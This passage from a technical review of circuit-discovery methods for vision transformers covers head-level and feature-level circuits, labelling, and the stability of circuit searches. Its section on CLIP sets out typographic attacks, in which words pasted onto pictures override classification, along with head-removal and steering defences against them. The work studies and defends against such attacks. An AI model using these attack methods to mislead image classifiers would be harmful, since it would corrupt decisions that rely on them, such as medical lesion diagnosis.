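No published work appears to have extended Vi-CD to attributes in this way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, propose "concept circuits" for interpreting and steering ViTs, but their approach starts from neuroscience and doesn't build on Vi-CD. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, where they trace how CLIP and DINO models recognise abstract concepts such as "angry" in icons. They start from the concept's logit and work backwards, giving the connection from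 unit $s$ to unit $t$ the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two units. This resembles EAP's score, except that zero takes the place of the activation on a second picture. Ding and colleagues therefore don't need to edit the anger out of an icon, but their weights have the usual weakness of first-order estimates. The units are also different from Vi-CD's. They come from sparse modules trained to imitate the MLPs, so the circuits connect features with names such as "fire" and "face" and contain no attention heads as nodes.

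## The heads that read text in CLIP

In CLIP, a word added to a picture can override what the picture shows. In an example from Liu and colleagues, pasting "Goose" onto a photograph of a cat makes the model classify it as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. This is a good test case for circuit methods because the word has a known position and disabling the right heads should remove a specific error. The same picture also exists without the word, whereas it is hard to remove a concept like a zebra's stripes without changing anything else.

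### Where the word reaches the CLS token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, studied five models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The smallest, ViT-B, has 144 heads and the largest, ViT-bigG, has 576. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear classifiers on the CLS token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other the written word.

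Accuracy on the object rose gradually across layers. Accuracy on the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and passed 99% by the last layer in every model. Attention steps consistently raised accuracy and MLPs tended to lower it, so Hufe and colleagues searched only the attention heads for the circuit.

The architecture guarantees part of this result, because only attention can bring information from the patches to the CLS token. An MLP may still help with reading even if accuracy falls after it. Both classifiers used only the CLS token, so they show when the word arrives there, but the patch tokens may have encoded it several layers earlier.

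### Scoring heads by attention to text

To find the heads that deliver the word, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little. They gave each head a typographic attention score, based on how much of the CLS token's attention to the patches falls on the text:

$$T_{l,h} = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} A^{l,h}_{\text{CLS},j}(x)}{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} A^{l,h}_{\text{CLS},j}(x)}$$

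Suppose the CLS token in one head gives a weight of 0.6 to itself, 0.3 to the text and 0.1 to the other patches. The picture then adds 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 to the head's score. A head with weights of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 also gets 0.75, although it gives the text only a tenth as much weight.

In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The classifier for the written word began to improve rapidly only after these heads.

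Because the text is always in the same place, a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would score highly even if it ignored text. Hufe and colleagues examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B more closely, using text at random positions. The CLS token's total attention to the patches was usually higher when a picture contained added text, and this total alone separated pictures with and without added text fairly well (an AUC of 0.887, where chance is 0.5). Many of the pictures that had high totals without added text turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. This is good evidence that the head responds to text, but they report it for only this head.

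### Building the circuit

The attention score only determines the order in which Dyslexify tests the heads. Starting with the highest-scoring head, it does the following:

1. Set the head's output at the CLS token to zero, along with the outputs of the heads already in the circuit. Leave what the heads write to the patch tokens unchanged.
2. If accuracy on pictures with text doesn't improve, put the head back and skip it.
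3. If accuracy improves, add the head to the circuit, unless accuracy on clean pictures would then be at least one percentage point below the original model's. In that case, stop.
4. Also stop after ten skipped heads in a row.

This procedure restores each head before testing the next, so it misses both heads when either one alone is enough to deliver the word.

The results on ImageNet-100 were:

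| Model | Heads removed | Clean pictures, before → after | Pictures with text, before → after | Text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

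The last column shows results for a simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the writing and blurs it before the picture goes to the unmodified model. Blurring beat Dyslexify in every model. It also gives an estimate of how much accuracy one can recover by making the word unreadable, though only a rough one because the blur hides part of the picture too. Removing eight heads from ViT-B gained about 92% as much accuracy as blurring did (19.9 points compared with 21.6), but removing 29 from ViT-G gained only 67% as much.

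Some improvement on this dataset was inevitable, because the search kept only heads whose removal helped on the same kind of picture. The results are more convincing on photographs of objects with words on Post-it notes, where accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points on one set of 180 and by 15 to 22 points on another set of 110. On two further collections of clean pictures, of food and aircraft, accuracy fell by at most 1.74 points. The method also worked on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of lesions, added text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and a circuit built for that model restored it to 81.4%.

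### Are these the heads that read?

Hufe and colleagues don't report the effect of removing the same number of random heads. This omission matters because averaging out random heads helped so much in Gandelsman and colleagues' Waterbirds test. But removing the heads that Hufe and colleagues selected raises accuracy, and general damage is much more likely to lower it.

A test of word recognition partly fills the gap. The model had to choose the word shown in a picture from a list. After Dyslexify, ViT-B's accuracy with the shorter lists fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, while its accuracy on clean photographs of objects hardly changed. So the eight heads matter far more for reading than for recognising objects. But ViT-H's accuracy fell only from 63.5% to 51.3%. The model kept about four fifths of its measured reading ability, so the circuit identified in it is far from complete.

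There is also an experiment that changes the heads' attention without deleting their output. Hufe and colleagues set the CLS token's attention to itself to a fixed value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to $1 - \alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ in the circuit's heads made the attack less effective, and lowering it made the attack more effective. (One figure caption states the opposite, but at $\alpha = 1$ a head takes nothing from any patch, so this must be the right direction.)

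This intervention is in one respect a better test than zeroing the heads. The highest-scoring head already shifts attention from the patches to the CLS token when a picture has no text, so a high $\alpha$ brings it fairly close to a state that occurs normally. Liu and colleagues use the same intervention with $\alpha = 1$ on the heads they select using random directions.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object that Dyslexify never checks what the attended tokens encode, and that attention weights are a noisier guide in deeper models. They learn a dictionary of features for each head and measure how strongly the text patches support those features. Suppressing the heads they select improved accuracy by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four sets of attacks, and lowered it by up to 1% on ordinary pictures.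 Another version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures.

Even with a perfect list of these heads, Dyslexify wouldn't remove the word from the model, because it blocks only what the heads write to the CLS token. Many systems that answer questions about pictures also use CLIP's patch tokens, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that the text can still reach such systems through those tokens.

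### Removing a direction instead of a head

Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD, their edge-by-edge search, on the same problem in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. To find a circuit for a written word, they reversed the roles of the pictures. The circuit must now preserve the model's behaviour on the picture with text, and the picture without text supplies the replacement activations. They did this for thirteen words that were effective in attacks. This selection matters because success varies widely between words. The word "orange" in large text succeeded on 56.5% of pictures, while "projectile" never succeeded.

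Deleting every component in a circuit could destroy a lot of unrelated information, so they remove only one direction from each component's output. If $z_j(x)$ is the output of component $j$ on picture $x$, and $x_i^{\text{text}}$ is picture $x_i$ with text added, the direction is

$$v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{z_j(x_i^{\text{text}})}{\|z_j(x_i^{\text{text}})\|} - \frac{z_j(x_i)}{\|z_j(x_i)\|}\right)$$

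The steering direction is a difference in means, computed from outputs scaled to length 1, and each of the fifty tokens has its own vector. The steering formula is the same as for the weapon circuits and changes an output only where it has a positive component along the direction.

For example, suppose a component outputs (3, 4) on a picture with text and (0, 5) on the same picture without it. Scaled to length 1, these are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and their difference, (0.6, −0.2), is the direction. Removing it completely from (3, 4) gives (1.5, 4.5). The output without text, (0, 5), has a negative component along the direction, so steering leaves it unchanged. The method can therefore weaken an attack with little harm to clean pictures.

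They tested large text, several small texts and "bezel" text, which runs along the border. Averaged over the attack words, the results were:

| Text | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy with text, before → after | Accuracy without text, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Bezel | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

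Żukowska and colleagues chose the steering strength that would reduce attack success by 90%, so that reduction is less informative than it looks. They did not fix the loss of clean accuracy in advance, and it was 1.2 points for large text and 7.2 points for bezel text. With large text, the model regained about two thirds of the accuracy it had lost to the text. They attribute the larger loss for bezel text to the more intrusive change to the picture. If they are right, the direction may represent the border as well as the word.

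The starting rates for small and bezel text also conflict with the success rates the paper lists elsewhere for each word in each style. For the words with detailed results, those rates average about 39% for large text, which agrees with the table, but about 61% for small text and 67% for bezel text. The table's near-identical starting rates suggest that the unsteered model may have been run on large-text pictures in all three cases, so the large-text result is the safest to rely on.

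Unlike Dyslexify, this experiment has a random control. Steering the same number of random edges lowered attack success much less, and less consistently, than steering the circuit's edges. Steering random edges from outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, didn't meaningfully lower it, and strong steering there sometimes raised it. So removing text directions from arbitrary edges isn't enough. However, the control apparently doesn't match the circuit's edges by layer or component type. If the circuit's edges come mostly from particular layers, random edges from those layers would be a stricter control.

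### Do the two methods find the same heads?

Nobody appears to have checked whether Dyslexify's heads overlap with those in Żukowska and colleagues' typographic circuits. Żukowska and colleagues cite Dyslexify but don't make the comparison, and they don't list the heads in their circuits.

Dyslexify's high-scoring heads in ViT-B are all in the second half of the network, whereas in Vi-CD, steering only the edges into early layers already reduced attack success substantially. Dyslexify scores only the CLS token's attention, so it can't find an early head that combines strokes into letters by moving information between patches. Vi-CD includes such heads, as well as MLPs. Both results could be right if early components recognise the word in the patch tokens and later heads carry it to the CLS token.

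One could compare the methods by running both on one model and counting how many of Dyslexify's eight heads appear in the Vi-CD circuits. The count would be hard to interpret without the size of those circuits, since a circuit with half of the model's 144 heads would include about four of the eight by chance. A better test might be to steer the Vi-CD circuit with those eight heads left out. If the attack then succeeded again, both methods would depend on the same route to the CLS token.

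### Why text is an easy case

Attention, interventions and a separate reading test all provide evidence that CLIP has late heads specialised in carrying written words to the CLS token. This evidence is about as good as any for a concept in a ViT, but written text is an unusually convenient concept to study.

Dyslexify requires the locations of the patches that contain the concept, and Vi-CD requires the same picture without the concept. Text meets both requirements because the researchers added it to the pictures. They also chose the word independently of the rest of the picture, so "goose" appears on both cats and lorries, and a head that only responds to animals won't be mistaken for a text head. Stripes are harder to isolate because in photographs they rarely appear without fur, legs and grass.

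Much like text, timestamps, watermarks and the "R" markers on X-rays occupy particular patches, and researchers can add them anywhere in any picture to see which heads respond. A concept like "taken in winter" has no particular patches to score, and there is no obvious way to add it to a picture without repainting most of the image.

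## Circuits built from concept features

A circuit made of attention heads shows which heads matter, but not which concept passes between them, because one head can carry several. A single neuron can also respond to several concepts, like the one Olah and colleagues found that responds to both cats and cars. Some researchers therefore build circuits from concept features, which they learn from the model's activations in the hope that each will respond to a single concept.

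### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a separate SAE for the residual stream at each layer. For a token $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

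Here $z$ contains the feature activations. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to make $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$.

Suppose each token is a vector of two numbers and the dictionary has three features: stripes at (1, 0), grass at (0, 1) and sky at (−0.7, −0.7). If the encoder uses the same directions and there is no offset, the token (3, 0.2) gives activations of 3, 0.2 and −2.24. With $k = 1$, only stripes remains, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 0.2). A dictionary can therefore hold more concepts than a token has numbers if few of them occur together, but any part of the token that the remaining features don't reconstruct goes into the error.

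The researchers trained SAEs on a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. To check whether features are easier to interpret than neurons, they mixed pictures of both and rated them without knowing which was which. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found features easier to interpret at every layer, though less so in the middle of the network, where a feature might represent something like the gap between two objects. Some early features depend on the patch grid. For example, one detects L-shaped corners only when the whole corner falls inside one patch.

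### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a vector contains, whereas a transcoder imitates what an MLP computes. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict its output:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. When Ding and colleagues replaced all twelve MLPs in CLIP with transcoders in their study of icons, accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. But each transcoder keeps 1,024 of its 49,152 features active, while a token has only 768 numbers. Having so many active features makes a close approximation less surprising and leaves more to explain in the circuits.

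Chen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can help predict the outputs of several MLPs:

$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l\,x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\,z^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the input to the MLP in layer $l$, $\hat y^l$ is the MLP's predicted output, and $\phi$ sets small activations to zero. A stripes feature in layer 3 can contribute directly to the predicted output in layer 9, whereas ordinary transcoders might need a chain of similar features in the layers between. But in the ViT, the layer 9 MLP computes its output only from its own input. The direct connection from layer 3 is a property of the transcoder, and the model may compute the same output differently.

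Chen and colleagues chose a dictionary of 6,144 features per layer with a sparsity level of 35, far sparser than Ding and colleagues' transcoders. Larger dictionaries and more active features improved reconstruction but made the features harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues tuned these settings on one CLIP model and reused them for the others.

### Edges between features

For a single picture, both studies use the edge weight $A_{s \to t}$ already given for Ding and colleagues' circuits, the activation $a_s$ of the source feature times the gradient of the target feature's activation. If both features belong to the same token and nothing in between responds, the gradient is the dot product of the source's decoder vector $d_s$ and the target's encoder vector $e_t$:

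$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

For example, a source with activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0.5) contributes 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 to a target with encoder vector (2, −2).

The dot product is the same for every picture, so Chen and colleagues use it to build what they call a global concept circuit. A source in a cross-layer transcoder has a decoder vector $d_{s,l}$ for each layer $l$ it writes to, and they add up those between the source and the target. They then multiply by how often the two features are active together:

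$$\hat w_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0,\ a_t > 0)\,\Big(\sum_l d_{s,l}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

This extra factor matters because thousands of features share one residual stream, and two unrelated features can have a large dot product. A pair with a dot product of 4 that is active together 1% of the time gets a weight of 0.04, while a pair with a dot product of 1 that is active together 20% of the time gets 0.2.

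The residual replacement model connects SAE features in adjacent layers and also includes the target's effect on the class logit $m$:

$$I(s \to t) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\,(a_s - \tilde a_s)$$

where $\tilde a_s$ is the source's median activation over the dataset. The search picks the features in the last layer that matter most to the logit, then works backwards, each time keeping the features with the strongest edges to those it has already selected.

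Many strong edges in this model connect features with similar directions, which the researchers take as evidence that the residual stream preserves features across layers. Such an edge may only mean that a feature was carried forward unchanged. In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, features for green run from layer 0 to layer 5. The more informative steps come later, when features for round shapes appear in layer 6, round fruits in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

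*Granular Concept Circuits* uses hidden units of a ViT's MLPs as nodes, rather than features from a learned dictionary. It starts with units whose activation on the chosen picture is in the top 1% across all pictures. It sets one unit to zero, measures how much the activation of each unit in the next layer falls, and keeps the targets with unusually large falls. The overlap between the pictures that most activate the source and those that most activate the target must also be above average for the layer. For example, if 20 of the source's top 50 pictures are also in the target's top 50, the overlap is 0.4.

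The overlap rule removes connections that make no sense to a person, but it can also remove connections from concepts that work in combination. For example, units for wheels and windows might together activate a unit for buses, even though most pictures with wheels or windows contain no bus.

| System | Nodes | Edges | Labels | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Granular Concept Circuits* | Hidden units of MLPs | Effect of zeroing the source, plus overlap of top pictures | People look at the top pictures | Zero the circuit and measure accuracy |
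| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | SAE features and error terms | Gradient estimate between adjacent layers | People label 6,600 features | Keep or remove the circuit and measure the logit |
| Chen and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder features | Dot product times joint activity, or activation times gradient | People look at the top pictures | Replace features with their averages |
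| Ding and colleagues | Transcoder features | Activation times gradient | A language model proposes words, and correlations assign them | Add noise to the circuit's features |

### Naming the features

A dictionary gives each feature a number, and someone has to work out what it represents. For the residual replacement model, researchers labelled 200 features in each layer by looking at the pictures and patches that activated them most, and cross-checked one another's labels. They tested the curve detectors more strictly by drawing curves at different angles. Each curve detector they examined in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. The circuit for a more complex curve detector ran from colour contrast to lines to curves, much like the curve circuits in InceptionV1.

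Ding and colleagues automated the labelling with GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI. They had it list ten words for things visible in each icon, then mark which words from the combined list applied to each icon. They labelled each feature with the words whose presence correlated best with its activation. When labelling a circuit for one icon, they discarded words that didn't apply to that icon, so a feature that responds to both red and circles is labelled only "red" on a picture of a red square.

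Discarding words in this way may make the circuits look more sensible than their features are. A feature that responds to a red square for some unknown reason can still receive only words that fit the picture. The labels for an "angry" icon will mention fire or a face whether or not the labeled features represent fire or faces in general.

The same problem affects Ding and colleagues' main interpretive claim, that ViTs recognise abstract concepts through concrete ones that stand for them, as fire stands for anger. They call this metonymic grounding. In a test of 300 links between important features and their target concepts, human annotators saw a specific relation in 74.6% of the links on which a majority agreed, compared with 22.9% for features paired with the wrong target. But the words came from icons of the target concept, so even a random word from an "angry" icon would often relate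 to anger. Comparing the chosen words with other words from the same icon would test whether the circuit selected the right ones.

Ding and colleagues also checked whether the circuits merely reflect which words occur together in CLIP's training captions. Across three sample sizes, the average correlation between a word's importance in a circuit and its association with the target in captions was only about 0.07. They conclude that co-occurrence in captions can't explain the circuits. However, noisy labels would also lower this correlation, so the result doesn't rule out co-occurrence as an explanation.

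### Removing the features

*Granular Concept Circuits* reports the largest effect. Zeroing the circuit's units lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units. These figures are averages over three models with quite different results:

| Model | Original | Random units removed | Circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.61% | 77.19% | 58.47% |
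| Swin-T | 81.92% | 81.34% | 36.92% |
| CLIP | 62.19% | 59.75% | 23.78% |

The fall was only 18.14 points in the plain ViT, which does not restrict attention to small windows as Swin-T does. The comparison with random units is also a weak test, because the search starts from units that respond unusually strongly to the picture, while most random units respond weakly, so removing them changes little. Removing equally active units from outside the circuit would show whether the connections helped to find the important ones. The study did test the connections directly, by removing and inserting them in order of strength, but only in the last block of ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

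Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 ImageNet classes. For each class, they replaced the ten earlier features with the highest global weights by their average activations. They repeated this with random features, and with features chosen by the dot product alone or by joint activity alone. Accuracy was:

| Model | Original | Global weight | Joint activity only | Dot product only | Random |
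|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The fall from 0.60 to 0.22 in CLIP is large for ten features out of tens of thousands. Joint activity and the dot product are harder baselines than random features because they also select features connected to the class. Their product, the global weight, has a much larger effect than either alone, which is good evidence that it identifies features the class depends on.

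The result for random features in CLIP is puzzling, however. On average, a feature in this dictionary is active on less than 1% of tokens, so replacing ten at random should change very little, yet accuracy rose by six points. If the test used all 50 validation pictures of each class, sampling error would be only about one point. Chen and colleagues don't explain the rise. They also don't report how the same ten replacements affect other classes, which would show whether the features belong to one class or support recognition in general.

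These tests remove features and measure the damage. The residual replacement model also does well in the opposite test, which keeps only the circuit working normally and sets every other feature to its median value. Over 1,500 ImageNet images and a range of circuit sizes, its faithfulness averaged 94.1% in the supervised ViT, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP. Random features gave about 30%, 28% and 27%. Circuits built from neurons with the same method reached only 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%.

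Features do better than neurons partly because only a few SAE features are active at a time. A circuit of a given size can therefore include a large share of the active features, whereas the same number of neurons is a small part of a dense vector. The scores also depend heavily on how the method estimates gradients. Replacing noise-corrected gradients with ordinary ones lowered the CLIP score from 82.3% to 52.2%.

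The companion test was much less informative, because removing random features eliminated 78% to 90% of the measured behaviour, compared with over 99% for removing the circuit. A third test removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers fell. The average fall was about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. This is better evidence for the connections than a change in the logit, but the test removes a whole layer's features at once, so it can't confirm any single edge. An older method developed for convolutional networks did equally well or slightly better on this test, despite much lower faithfulness.

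Ding and colleagues' circuits are not sufficient on their own. They average 162 features per image, and keeping only those features recovered hardly more of the logit than keeping a random set. Adding back the most active 3% of the features outside the circuit recovered about half the logit, and adding back 4% recovered 98%. Ding and colleagues describe the circuit as a necessary backbone and the added features as a small complement.

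"Small" is misleading if the percentages refer to all of the model's features. CLIP's twelve transcoders have 589,824 features, so 4% is about 23,600, or nearly 150 times the size of the circuit. About 5% of features are active on a typical picture, so restoring 4% brings back around four fifths of the active features. The evidence that the circuit is necessary is stronger. When a random set replaced the circuit, the prediction stayed close to the fully ablated level however many other features were restored.

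They also added noise to the features that carry most of the flow towards the logit. At the highest noise level, the negative log-likelihood of the correct concept rose by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the flow they disturbed. A rise of 2 makes the correct concept about seven times less likely. Adding noise to the same number of random features had almost no effect, but most of those were probably inactive.

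### Graffiti and waterbirds

A useful circuit should also help correct a model. Many ImageNet pictures of freight cars show graffiti, and a ViT can learn to treat graffiti as evidence for "freight car". Chen and colleagues search for such shortcuts automatically by looking for features that have a high weight towards a class concept but are rarely active together with it. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had identified.

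But elsewhere they treat a high weight between features that are rarely active together as a sign of interference between unrelated features. The measurements differ, since the search for shortcuts counts joint activity only on pictures of the class, but it is still unclear whether such a weight indicates a shortcut or interference. Removing the feature and checking whether the model's output changes can resolve this.

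The residual replacement model paper did this for seven classes with known shortcuts. For each class, the shortcut feature (graffiti, for example) was found by eye in the circuit for a single picture and removed from the model. The average AUC for distinguishing pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the shortcut rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (0.849 to 0.848). A method that analyses all the training pictures of each class reached an AUC of 0.917. This is a strong result for features found in one picture per class, although the paper does not compare it with removing another strongly active feature.

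Chen and colleagues tested their features on Waterbirds. Using CLIP ViT-B/32 with a linear classifier on its output, they built one circuit from pictures with water backgrounds and another from pictures with land backgrounds. They assumed the features common to both circuits identify birds, and replaced the other features with their averages.

| Features removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
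|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random, from the highly active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Background features from SAE circuits | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Background features from a later type of SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Concepts removed by hand from the final embedding | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Background features from cross-layer transcoder circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The random control is better here than in the ImageNet test because it draws on active features. It lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land by 26 points, while the circuit raised it by 23.

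However, both groups in the table have land backgrounds. A change that made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often would also raise the second column and slightly lower the first, and the random control seems to have caused the opposite shift, towards "landbird". Accuracy on landbirds on water would reveal such a shift, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment with location heads is easier to interpret in this respect because they reported accuracy for the worst of all four combinations of bird and background.

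### Where the heads went

None of the four systems has attention heads as nodes. This omission is serious in a ViT because an MLP feature in a patch token can affect the predicted class only if a head carries its information to the CLS token.

Chen and colleagues' global weights omit the attention heads. The weights multiply what one feature writes by what another reads, without any head's value-output matrix in between, so they describe paths that stay within one token. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders mainly capture MLP pathways and reflect attention only indirectly. Their comparison of models is therefore also limited to connections between MLP features. They find the strongest connections in the deep layers of CLIP, in the shallow and middle layers of DINO, and between neighbouring layers in the supervised ViT, but the models might look quite different if the comparison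 included attention.

Ding and colleagues derive their edge weight in the same way and cite work on language models for a derivation that includes attention. They also average activations over patches, which hides the gap because a feature in a patch and a feature at the CLS token no longer appear to be in different places. For icons that spell out a word, they found paths in CLIP from features for colours and strokes to features for text. These paths were much weaker in DINOv2, which was not trained on captions. But the CLIP paths don't include the heads that Hufe and colleagues found carry written words to the CLS token.

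The other two systems include the effect of attention without attributing it to heads. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, zeroing a unit changes the input to the next layer's heads, so the measured fall in later units includes those heads' response. In the residual replacement model, the nodes describe the whole residual stream, including what heads have written to it, and the gradients pass through attention. The researchers left out the heads because tracing interactions between hundreds of tokens would make the circuits too large to read. They acknowledge that the model doesn't explain what attention does.

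Leaving out the heads can also change which concept appears more important. Suppose a head gives a zebra's flank an attention weight of 0.5, and the flank's token has 2 units of a stripes feature and 3 units of a fur feature. If a zebra feature at the CLS token sums these weighted inputs, its activation is 0.5 × (2 + 3) = 2.5. With attention held fixed, the edge from stripes is 1 and the edge from fur is 1.5. But if the head attends to the flank because of the stripes, and its weight would fall to 0.1 without them, removing the stripes would leave an activation of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. That is a loss of 2.2, so stripes matter more than fur even though the graph gives fur the larger edge.

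Gradients through the softmax would capture some of this. The residual replacement model corrects for noise by removing some backward paths and rescaling others, so how much it captures depends on which paths remain.

One remedy is to divide the heads themselves into features. The residual replacement paper cites work by Kissane and colleagues that applies SAEs to attention layer outputs in language models. In CLIP, Liu and colleagues' label-free method for typographic attacks learns a dictionary for each head, and Gentile and colleagues split each head's value-output matrix into directions. These approaches describe what a head outputs, but explaining why it attends to a particular patch requires dividing the attention scores as well.

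In principle, the same dictionary can do this. If each token is a sum of features, with activation $a_{i,s}$ for feature $s$ in token $i$, then the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{s}\sum_{t} a_{i,s}\,a_{j,t}\; d_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_t$$

This ignores offsets, reconstruction errors and normalisation. With 35 active features in each token, a head has 1,225 such terms for every pair of tokens. A large term for "animal" at the CLS token and "stripes" in a patch would mean that the head attends more to striped patches when the CLS token represents an animal. None of the four systems computes these terms. Goldberg and colleagues test whether $W_Q^\top W_K$ aligns with a concept vector. Their test covers only the case where $s$ and $t$ are the same concept, so it would miss this head.

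## When a circuit is an artefact of the method

Vi-CD's circuits include the attention heads that circuits of concept features leave out. But repeating the search on new pictures of the same class returns a different circuit, even when both circuits classify those pictures well. A circuit can therefore pass a faithfulness test and still be partly an artefact of the search.

### The same class, a different circuit

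Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD twenty times for each of ten ImageNet classes, with a different sample of 128 pictures each time. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. At those similarities, two circuits of 200 edges each share 150 to 178 edges, so 11% to 25% of each circuit is missing from the other.

About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. This figure presumably excludes edges that never appeared in any run, since each circuit contains under a tenth of the model's edges. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. In both the supervised ViT-B and CLIP, most of the edges from heads to later attention layers and MLPs appeared in fewer than half the runs. This makes it harder to study how heads work together, because those are the edges that would show it.

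Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to the model. They argue that it contains several partly overlapping sets of connections that can each perform the task, and that one should think of the search as producing a distribution over plausible circuits.

The variation could also come from the search, which keeps an edge if its measured effect exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.055, as it was for "zebra" in ViT-B, and the effect of an edge varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.1. An edge with a true average effect of 0.05 should be removed, but its measured effect will exceed the threshold about 29% of the time on 128 pictures and 44% of the time on eight. An edge with a true effect of 0.02 would almost never be kept on 128 pictures, but would be kept 16% of the time on eight.

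If sampling noise causes the instability, circuits should become more stable as the sample grows, and they did at every step from 8 to 128 pictures. Sampling noise may also explain why edges from heads are less stable. One head usually contributes less than a whole MLP, so more of its edges would lie close to the threshold.

The most likely explanation for the variation between circuits is that noise determines which of two interchangeable edges the search removes, and the circuit works with either one. Redundancy alone wouldn't be enough, because a search that always tested the edges in the same order would remove the same one every time unless the samples differed in some way. Żukowska and colleagues describe something like this in their appendix, where small differences in which edges the search selects can compound into larger ones. The model might also use different edges for different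 photographs, for instance close-ups of a zebra's flank and pictures of a distant herd.

One could distinguish between these explanations by taking two circuits for the same class and cutting, in the full model, the edges that appear in only one of them. If the edges are alternatives, cutting either circuit's unique edges alone should do little damage, but cutting both sets together should do a lot. If cutting both sets also does little, most of those edges were noise. Żukowska and colleagues don't report this test.

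*CIRCUS* shows for the language models Gemma and Llama that changing the threshold also changes the circuit, and proposes keeping only the edges that appear at every setting. The resulting circuit was 28 times smaller than the union of all the circuits and retained 86% of the full graph's causal influence. For a method that only ranks edges, these would be the edges that pass the strictest threshold. The idea is more useful for Vi-CD, where each removal affects the later ones.

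### What a certificate guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to make circuits provably stable. Their procedure can wrap around any search:

1. Delete each example picture at random with probability $p$ and run the search on the rest. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Count the share of runs in which each component, such as a neuron or an edge, ends up in the circuit.
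3. Keep the component if this share reliably exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if the share of runs without it does. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

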